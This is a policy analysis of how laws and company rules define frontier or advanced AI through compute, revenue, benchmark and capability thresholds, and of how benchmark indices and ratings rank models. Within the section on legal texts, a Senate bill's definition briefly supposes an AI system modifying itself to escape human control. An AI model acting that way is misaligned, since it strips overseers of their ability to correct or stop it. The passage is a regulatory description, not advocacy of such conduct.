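| 2 | $5.92 |
| 3 | $0.46 |

The rate varies widely between tests. Epoch AI reports that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. These figures measure the cost of running a model, and the cost of training one to a given level of ability may fall at a different rate. PauseAI expects training costs to keep falling, and warns that potentially superintelligent models might one day cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

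A rule tied to GPT-4 therefore covers more and more developers even if its wording stays the same. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute could say that its call for a pause affected "a very small pool of actors". By December 2024, Metaculus had accepted that people could download a model as capable as the original GPT-4. It resolved its question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* as Yes, well before the deadline at the end of 2026. The same pause today would cover almost every new commercial language model. Some campaigners would welcome that, but a regulator with a small staff would struggle to enforce it.

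A compute limit has the opposite problem. As training methods improve, developers can match GPT-4 with fewer operations, so more models of the same ability fall below 10^25 operations. PauseAI's condition about capabilities would still cover them, but it would also cover many small developers. A rule could instead compare new models with the most advanced ones of the day, as the EU's AI Act does, but then a model as capable as GPT-4 would drop out of scope once the leading models were far enough ahead.

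Like the pause letter's threshold, OpenAI's rule will cover more models over time. As Astra's abilities become cheaper to reproduce, OpenAI's smaller models will gain them too, and the company will have to monitor more of its routine training. For a safety rule, this is better than covering too little, because an ability is just as dangerous in a cheap model. But as monitoring becomes more expensive, OpenAI will have a reason to replace Astra with a stronger model as the threshold, and it can do that without anyone else's agreement.

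## How do laws define advanced AI?

OpenAI can change its own monitoring rule at any time, but a law takes longer to change, and a company that misreads it may be fined. The EU's AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones and also uses a fixed amount of training compute. California and New York use compute and revenue. The US government has ordered a secret test of hacking ability, and a few American texts compare AI with people.

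### The EU's moving definition

Under the EU's AI Act, a "general-purpose" model must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant, so the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published non-binding guidelines. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the criteria are at least 10^23 operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is about half a percent of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so a model can be "general-purpose" under EU law and still be far short of AGI. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* adds that a model limited to video can qualify if it is flexible enough.

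The EU AI Act places heavier duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are mainly models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) and Recital 111, an explanatory note in the Act, describe these as abilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

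This is a moving-frontier threshold, and it is hard to apply by itself because the Act doesn't list the most advanced models or the tests for comparing them. Article 51 therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that a model will reach it. The provider can then argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and might submit benchmark results or scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training. The duties still apply while the Commission decides, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). DLA Piper notes that good safeguards don't exempt a provider, because it must show that the model doesn't pose the risk in the first place.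 The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules by demanding access to a model, imposing fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or having a model withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

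### How the number and the definition drift apart

The threshold of 10^25 operations was close to the frontier when GPT-4 led the field, at about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 4.6 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, so the threshold is only about 2 percent of Grok-3's compute. GPT-4 still exceeds the threshold but is no longer among the most advanced models.

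The definition and the number can therefore give different answers about the same model.

| | Matches the most advanced models | Doesn't match them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 operations | Heavier duties apply | Heavier duties apply unless the Commission accepts the provider's argument |
| Below 10^25 operations | Meets the definition, but without the presumption someone has to show it | Ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model for its impact |

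More models are crossing the threshold. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above it and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, three to nine times the 33 on Epoch AI's list.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, say they assumed the heavier duties would apply to a much smaller group, only about five to 15 providers. Their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, also includes a warning that the threshold may soon cover less advanced models too.

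The chairs estimated the number of companies, however, while the forecasts are for the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, some of which may not sell in the EU. The number of companies in mid-2025 was therefore within the range the chairs expected, even though the list included models well behind the leaders, such as Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large. The mismatch becomes serious only if many new companies cross the threshold, which is likely as computing gets cheaper.

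To address this problem, the Act requires the Commission to adjust the number when necessary. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of additional models were about to cross the threshold.

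Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. Predictability is a better argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it, because a higher threshold only releases companies from duties. A better reason to be cautious about raising it is that some of the models this would exempt might be dangerous, even if they are no longer among the best.

The number is also imprecise. It includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, but not for failed experiments. The guidelines accept estimates within 30 percent of the true figure, so a company could report a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations as 8.4 × 10^24 and conclude in good faith that it was below the threshold. Outside estimates are even less certain. When developers don't publish enough detail, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method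 on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, but the true figure could easily be below the threshold.

A compute threshold can also fail to capture increases in ability. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. DLA Piper reports seeing fine-tuning that quickly changed a model's capabilities using far less compute. If someone made a general model good at hacking this way, the Commission would have to detect the new ability some other way.

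In July 2025 the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three were on the market before August 2, 2025, so the transition period gives their providers until August 2027 to comply. By then the companies will be able to argue, correctly, that these models no longer match the most advanced ones and so fall outside the definition.

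### The Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code of Practice also uses comparisons between models, but to reduce a company's duties. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. There must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

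The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- the company can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause that kind of harm;
- its scores on benchmarks of general ability, and of abilities relevant to that risk, are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin;
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

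Suppose the reference model scores 70 for general ability, 40 for biology and 55 for hacking, and a new model scores 60, 38 and 60. The new model qualifies on biological risk, because neither its general score nor its biology score is higher than the reference model's. It probably doesn't qualify on cyber risk, because its hacking score is five points higher, although the Code lets a company disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Averaging the three scores would hide the higher hacking score, because the new model's average is lower.

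A model that qualifies doesn't need independent evaluation for that risk, and its provider doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to study it. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. These exemptions are a real saving for a company that releases a cheaper version of an older model.

This works better than most named-model thresholds because the company usually owns both models. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well enough. To use a rival's model, the company would need all the information required for a full risk assessment, including the parameters, so it can't easily excuse its own model by pointing to a competitor's.

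The rule is weakest for models released before July 2025, which can be references without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as nobody has reason to think their risks unacceptable. An absence of known problems is weaker evidence of safety than an assessment, especially if few people looked for them. A newer model can be a reference only after the full assessment, so one that skipped parts of it shouldn't qualify. This should keep a company from approving a long series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, by using each one as the reference for the next. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

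The Code also exempts a company from its security measures if the company's model has capabilities inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the Code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at everything. A model that is weaker than a free one on average could still be much better at designing toxins, which would make it worth stealing.

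### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a fixed computing threshold instead of comparing models. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a "frontier model" as one trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold. It also counts later training, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

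Both states reserve their heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chairs of the EU's Code wanted to cover a similar group, but the states' rule is much simpler than the EU's.

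Epoch AI's estimates put the compute threshold at only about five times GPT-4's training compute, and Grok-3's training compute at more than four times the threshold. If these estimates are even roughly right, the law covers models that already exist. Brookings would then be wrong to state that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

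New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined thresholds for computation and spending. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. Models distilled from a frontier model (trained with the larger model or its outputs) also counted if their compute cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this spending test with the $500 million revenue test.

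The change matters most for well-funded startups. A company that raised $3 billion from investors, spent $1 billion on training and had no customers would have been a large developer under the original text. It is not a large developer under the amended text, even if its model is the most capable in the world. Revenue is a sign of whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is poor evidence of what the company's models can do.

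A revenue threshold has a practical advantage because a company can tell from its accounts which duties it will have in the coming year, whatever its rivals do. The compute threshold is almost as clear, since companies plan their training runs in advance. However, neither threshold adjusts automatically. As more companies pass 10^26 operations, the revenue test will increasingly determine which of them have the heavier duties. Inflation and market growth will also bring more companies above $500 million.

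If a company distills a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train into one that takes 10^24, the smaller model may keep many of the larger one's abilities. It could still fall below a compute threshold if the larger model's training isn't counted. DLA Piper reports that the EU guidelines count that training when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose.

### The classified benchmark

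A June 2026 US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The head of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

The label makes a model eligible for a voluntary program. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this program to create a licensing requirement. President Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration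 with AI Developers*.

The order covers frontier models based on how well they perform at an ability that worries the government, not on their rank among other models or the number of operations used to train them. Despite the name, a covered frontier model therefore doesn't have to be at the frontier, and a small, efficient model can qualify even if a huge but harmless one doesn't. A model that meets the threshold still qualifies when better ones appear, unless officials raise the threshold.

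Because the test is secret, a developer can't check whether its own model meets the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", promises to share results only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for an answer. A developer who disagrees with the result has little basis for challenging it. Secrecy has some justification, since a published test could end up in training data or show attackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. But officials could publish the type of tasks and the required success rate while keeping the tasks private, as the makers of many benchmarks do.

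This vagueness matters because the label could have consequences outside the voluntary program. Wilson Sonsini warns that a model designated for its hacking ability is a strong candidate for export controls, which the order doesn't address.

Four imaginary models show how differently these rules work.

| Model | EU's heavier duties | SB 53 and RAISE | June 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large company's new model with GPT-4's compute and abilities | Presumed to apply, but the company can argue that the model is behind the frontier | Not a frontier model | Unlikely to qualify |
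| A startup's model that equals the best, with 3 × 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Apply | Frontier model, but only the lighter duties | Depends on hacking ability |
| A model that equals the best with 5 × 10^24 operations | Apply under the definition, without the presumption | Not a frontier model | Depends on hacking ability |
| A small model that is superb at hacking and useless at everything else | Probably don't apply, because it isn't general-purpose | Not a frontier model | Could qualify |

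The last model might be the most dangerous of the four, and only the voluntary program is likely to cover it.

### Superintelligence and AGI in legal texts

None of these rules mentions human performance, and most texts that do are appeals, bills or plans. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it.

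A regulator couldn't apply those words as written. "All humans" includes the best person in the world, whose performance can't be established by testing a sample of people. To apply "essentially all", a regulator would need a list of tasks and a permitted number of failures, and to apply "significantly", a margin. Even with those details, the test would come too late to prevent development, as with the pause letter of 2023. A ban on superintelligence would probably have to limit compute instead, with the limit set well below the level the ban was meant to prevent.

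The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, requires "artificial superintelligence" to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across most domains or tasks. It must also be able to work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill's performance threshold is lower than that of the DeepMind scale, which requires superintelligence to outperform all humans. Matching people at most tasks is closer to what other definitions call AGI.

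Inspectors could test whether a system works autonomously for a week. Its potential for self-modification would be harder to judge, since any AI that writes good code might be able to alter its own software. But a company's duties under the bill would depend on training compute rather than on these judgments or the comparison with humans. Developers would have to submit systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing program, which would look for superintelligence among other dangers.

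The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 needs an even less precise definition of AGI. It directs the Pentagon to form a committee to study how AI might develop toward AGI and how that would affect the armed forces. No company gains or loses anything if the committee's members disagree about whether a particular model counts as AGI.

### Should the line move with the frontier?

A moving threshold lets lawmakers regulate the newest models without guessing how much compute or ability such models will have in five years. It also keeps the regulator's workload fairly stable. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. With five to 15 providers, that would be seven to 20 people per provider. If the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP and 306 models each needed a separate review, there would be about one person for every three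 models.

The most serious fault is that a dangerous model can drop out of scope without becoming any safer. Suppose the best model of its year can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Two years later, when much better models exist, a new company releases a model with the first model's abilities. Read strictly, the EU definition would not cover the new model. The original developer had to assess the danger, but the new company might never do so. The White House commitments of 2023 had a similar gap for companies that stayed just behind the leader.

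The Commission replies that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models, so an ability that was alarming when new may become manageable. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix software flaws. It is much less convincing for biology, because people can't be protected from disease as easily as software can be patched. The Commission can still designate an older model for its impact, but only after someone recognizes the danger.

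The other fault is that a company can't know its duties without knowing what its rivals' models can do. It can pay to use the public ones, but it can't test those that competitors keep for internal use. The Act's word "recorded" may exclude these internal models, since a capability that nobody outside the company has seen is hardly on record. Timing is a harder problem, because a company that plans a training run in January for release in September would have to predict what its competitors will have released by then. The leading companies can also change places within weeks, as they did in late 2025.

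The fixed number in the AI Act solves much of this second problem. A company knows how many operations it plans to use, so it knows whether it must notify the Commission. It needs to compare itself with rivals only if it wants to be released from the heavier duties. That burden is reasonable because the company has the best access to its own model. But DLA Piper notes that the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced. A company whose model is slightly behind the leader but level with the third-best model can't tell whether its argument for release will succeed.

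If the Commission raises the compute threshold, models that are as dangerous as before can fall out of scope. To keep them covered, a law needs a threshold based on what a model can do. Under Recital 111, benchmarks should supplement the compute number, and the European Commission's *New JRC collection* (2025) includes a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. The Code already requires companies to set measurable levels of dangerous ability for most risks and to plan safeguards for each level. These levels stay relevant when a competitor releases a better model, but they apply only to models that already have the heavier duties.

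If the EU kept every dangerous level of ability permanently in scope, the number of covered models would grow each year as those abilities became cheaper. Building on the Code's reference-model rule, the EU could require a full assessment for the first model to reach a level and a shorter one for later models that are no more capable. For newcomers to benefit, the AI Office would have to let them compare their models with another company's. That would require someone to share details that companies now keep secret.

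## How can anyone tell that one model surpasses another?

The EU's definition of the most advanced models, the White House commitments and OpenAI's monitoring rule all require someone to compare the overall ability of two models. The comparison is easy if one model scores higher on every test, because it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. If each model leads on some tests, the ranking depends on how much each test counts.

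Suppose Model A scores 90 in mathematics, 60 in coding and 70 on long documents, while Model B scores 70, 75 and 72.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 73.3 | 72.3 | A |
| Mathematics counts for half, the others for a quarter each | 77.5 | 71.8 | A |
| Coding counts for half, the others for a quarter each | 70.0 | 73.0 | B |
| Number of tests won | 1 | 2 | B |

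Even "equal weights" can mean different things. Researchers often divide each score by the test's standard deviation so that tests with widely spread scores don't dominate. If the standard deviation is 20 points in mathematics and on documents but only 5 in coding, A's 20-point lead in mathematics becomes one standard deviation and B's 15-point lead in coding becomes three, and B then wins with equal weights.

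When two models are close in ability, the better one rarely scores higher on every test. A model that is slightly better at everything might have a 70 percent chance of outscoring the other on any one test. If the results are independent, it will score higher on all of ten tests only about 3 percent of the time.

GPT-6 Astra's first week shows how much the choice of tests can matter. At launch on September 3, 2026, Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index the next day, which put Astra four points ahead. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that by September 9, after another revision, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1. The company had good reasons for the changes. For example, it dropped a test that no longer separated the best models.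 But a rule covering any model "more capable than Sol" on this index would have excluded Astra on September 3 and included it on September 4.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) proposes using benchmark scores to apply the EU's definition. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

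The method uses principal component analysis (PCA). Each model can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its coding score on the other. If models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, the points form a long, sloping cloud. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line becomes its overall score. The same calculation works with more than two tests.

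Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated it in five steps:

1. They collected 33 models' scores on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and HumanEval (programming problems).
2. They subtracted each benchmark's average from its scores and divided by a scale factor, so that all four had a similar spread.
3. They ran PCA to find the line along which the models differ most, called the first principal component.
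4. They turned each model's position on that line into a score.
5. They set the cut-off at the score of a reference model.

With benchmark results written as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is:

Score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

Here K is the result on MMLU-Pro, S on GPQA-Diamond, M on MATH level 5 and P on HumanEval.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, achieved results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the actual choice of reference model to the regulator, and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

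The four multipliers differ mainly because some benchmarks have more widely spread scores. Once the spreads are equal, the weights are 26, 25, 25 and 23 percent, so the result is very close to a plain average. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simpler version that averages the scores directly, which would suit a law better because companies could follow the calculation and challenge it.

PCA still leaves the problem of choosing weights, because it gives the most weight to tests whose scores rise and fall together, whether or not they measure what matters most. Adding three more mathematics tests would tilt the result toward mathematics. Even with the existing four tests, OpenAI's o3-mini scores 3.11 and o1-preview 2.79, although each leads on two. Nearly all of o3-mini's advantage comes from MATH, where it got 95 percent to o1-preview's 73. Without that term, the formula would put o1-preview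 ahead.

The overall ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time, the new rankings had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original (measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings), so about 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed places. They consider this robust enough for practical use. It probably is for telling a weak model from a strong one, but closely matched models are the most likely to change places, and a legal dispute would concern models close to the cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, would have matched GPT-4o's score with 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-Diamond.

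Testing errors can distort the ranking more than the choice of weights does. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text a model produces) before giving an answer. The table also implausibly gives Llama-2-7B, a small older model, a slightly higher MATH score than o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. Under a real law, an error like DeepSeek-R1's could exempt an advanced model from the requirements.

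### Do those benchmarks still separate models?

The four benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading models well. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that HumanEval was saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly so. o3-mini scored 95 percent on MATH, which left little room for improvement. GPQA-Diamond lasted longer, but Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index in September 2026.

A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90. If two models both score between 96 and 99 percent on every test, their totals can differ by at most 0.30, which is less than the gap between o3-mini and o1-preview. The formula can still show that a model is well below GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is now far behind the frontier.

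As a remedy, the proposal calls for reviewing the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, and for replacing a benchmark once its three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. The replacement may come too late, because a test with errors in its answer key can stop distinguishing between models while their scores are still well below 100 percent. The regulator could lower the maximum for such tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want to add tests of longer programming and machine-learning tasks, which were harder for the models of the time.

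A company normally wants high scores, but under this proposal a low score could spare it legal duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage companies from failing deliberately, since customers see the same benchmarks. This is only partly convincing, because a company could advertise results from elaborate prompting and give the regulator lower ones from the simple procedure the regulator prescribes, and both would be accurate. The proposal's other safeguards are stronger. It bans training on the test questions, either to raise or to lower a score, and if the regulator gets much better performance with the same method, the regulator's results take precedence.

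### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Replacing old benchmarks makes it hard to compare new models with earlier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this with item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 can be used to place all three tests on the same scale.

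Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark that preceded ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of about 145. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

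In September 2026, Astra had an ECI of 166 and Fable 5.1 had an ECI of 164. On a test with a difficulty of 165, the formula would predict scores of about 52 percent for Astra and 48 percent for Fable 5.1 if the test had WeirdML's slope, or about 55 and 45 percent if it had ARC-AGI's. ARC-AGI itself is much too easy for both models, and their predicted scores on it are 98.7 and 98.0 percent.

A two-point gap is also small compared with the changes in the index itself. By late October, Mantell and Stewart scored Fable 5.1 at 166, two points higher than in September. Epoch AI says it fits all the data together, so new results for other models can shift a model's score. It publishes a 90 percent interval for most models, and a rule based on the ECI should require a gap clearly larger than the uncertainty. Forecasters also have to account for changes in the index. Manifold's *What will be the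 highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if Epoch AI changes its method, but lets the resolver adjust the scores if their meaning changes.

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 77 percent of the time, and probably less often when the models are close in ability. Epoch AI also cautions that comparing models released years apart raises these correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything.

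### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25 percent. The weights are easy to see but not necessarily correct. In the version that produced the September tie, coding and science counted for 20 percent each and the other two categories for 30 percent each.

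The AI researcher Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 as an example. Its total of 26.0 combines 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. A model with 26 in every category would have the same total but score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

A single set of weights can't suit every user, so Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each ability appears in the profession's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, office-style projects count for 30 percent and business knowledge for 25 percent.

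In November 2026, two composite indices ranked different models first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weak results in software engineering. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out other fields, such as real estate. Both rankings could be right, because the two indices weight different kinds of work.

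### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes instead of test scores. A rating system such as Elo, which chess players use, turns the votes into numbers. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same curve as the ECI's, with the opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91 percent. Small leads take many votes to establish. A model that wins 52 percent of comparisons is about 14 points ahead, and distinguishing that from an even match with 95 percent confidence takes about 2,400 votes.

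Votes have two advantages over a fixed test. There is no maximum score, so the best models can keep pulling ahead of one another, and users keep asking new questions, which makes memorized answers less useful. But a rating depends on who votes and what they ask. As Costa notes, systems like Chatbot Arena measure how useful people find the answers, and the mix of questions keeps changing. If most users ask for emails and recipes, a model that is much better at physics will get only a slightly higher rating.

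Voters may also reward appearance. Artificial Analysis tests models on office-style projects and uses AI judges to rate analysis and presentation separately. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's and it met more of the task requirements, but Sol's presentation was better. Voters who judged mainly by appearance would have preferred Sol.

A single rating also can't represent preferences that form a circle. Because models have different strengths, A might usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that going from a 50 percent chance of winning to 73 and then 88 percent doesn't necessarily mean gaining equal units of ability. Votes can show that one model usually wins, but not how much more it can do.

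### How far can the scores be trusted?

Models can score higher without becoming more capable if a test's questions and answers end up in their training data, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test's problems but has memorized the answers to a fifth of them, which are no easier or harder than the rest. It scores 68 percent and outranks a model that scores 65 without memorizing any answers. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, so these models may be further behind the leaders than their scores suggest.

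Private questions reduce this risk. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent on September 4 and raised it to 45 percent in the next revision. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public benchmarks so that companies can test their own models, but would let the regulator use hidden questions to catch cheating.

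Even a fair test stops distinguishing between the best models once they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years, less time than many laws take to pass.

Scores also depend on the software and computation the tester gives the model. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with different software around the model. Costa cites research in which changing the computation allowed per answer changed the models' ranking. A rule that uses Astra as its bar must therefore specify a reasoning setting and a budget. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. With a limit of $5 per task, Fable 5.1 would have had to run at a lower setting, and Astra might have scored higher.

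Developers' own figures can also change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI altered several of the scores in its launch announcement within about a day. Anyone who compares models on launch-day figures should therefore record when they copied them.

Costa's August 2026 audit of the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress covers 62 selected systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, to find where outsiders can relate one kind of measurement to another. Only seven systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All the open-weight systems have compute estimates but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one from 2026, have no compute estimate.

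The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program. If its tasks favor one style of model, the error will affect all 52 results. Costa's sample isn't a census, so these shares don't describe all AI research, but they show how much a forecast can depend on one group's choices.

Replacing a benchmark with a new version also makes comparisons of progress less reliable. To check whether the two versions measure progress on the same scale, researchers need models tested on both. Costa had seven such models for METR's two versions and six for MMLU and MMLU-Pro. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent change in scale would take about 23 to 31 models. He proposes using separate measurements, including cost, reliability and results in real workplaces, without combining them into a single total.

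### What a general score can hide

A general score can leave out the ability a safety rule is meant to address. The Joint Research Centre formula includes no test of hacking or of help with biological weapons. If a company trained a modest model to be superb at hacking and its other abilities stayed the same, the model's score would rise only if the training also helped with HumanEval's short programming problems.

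Adding a hacking test might not help much. PCA's first component gives little weight to a test whose scores don't correlate with scores on the others, and specialized training can weaken that correlation. In a plain average of ten tests, a rise from 20 to 90 percent in hacking would raise the average by seven points, and a fall of eight points on each of the other nine would cancel that gain.

This has happened with real models. On its launch day, Astra scored level with its predecessor, Sol, on the Intelligence Index, but OpenAI reported 100 percent for Astra and 78.5 percent for Sol on ExploitBench, a security test. On a reverse-engineering test, in which a model must work out what a compiled program does, Astra succeeded within four attempts 99.2 percent of the time and Sol 68.7 percent. Someone who relied on the index would have concluded that Astra was no more dangerous than Sol.

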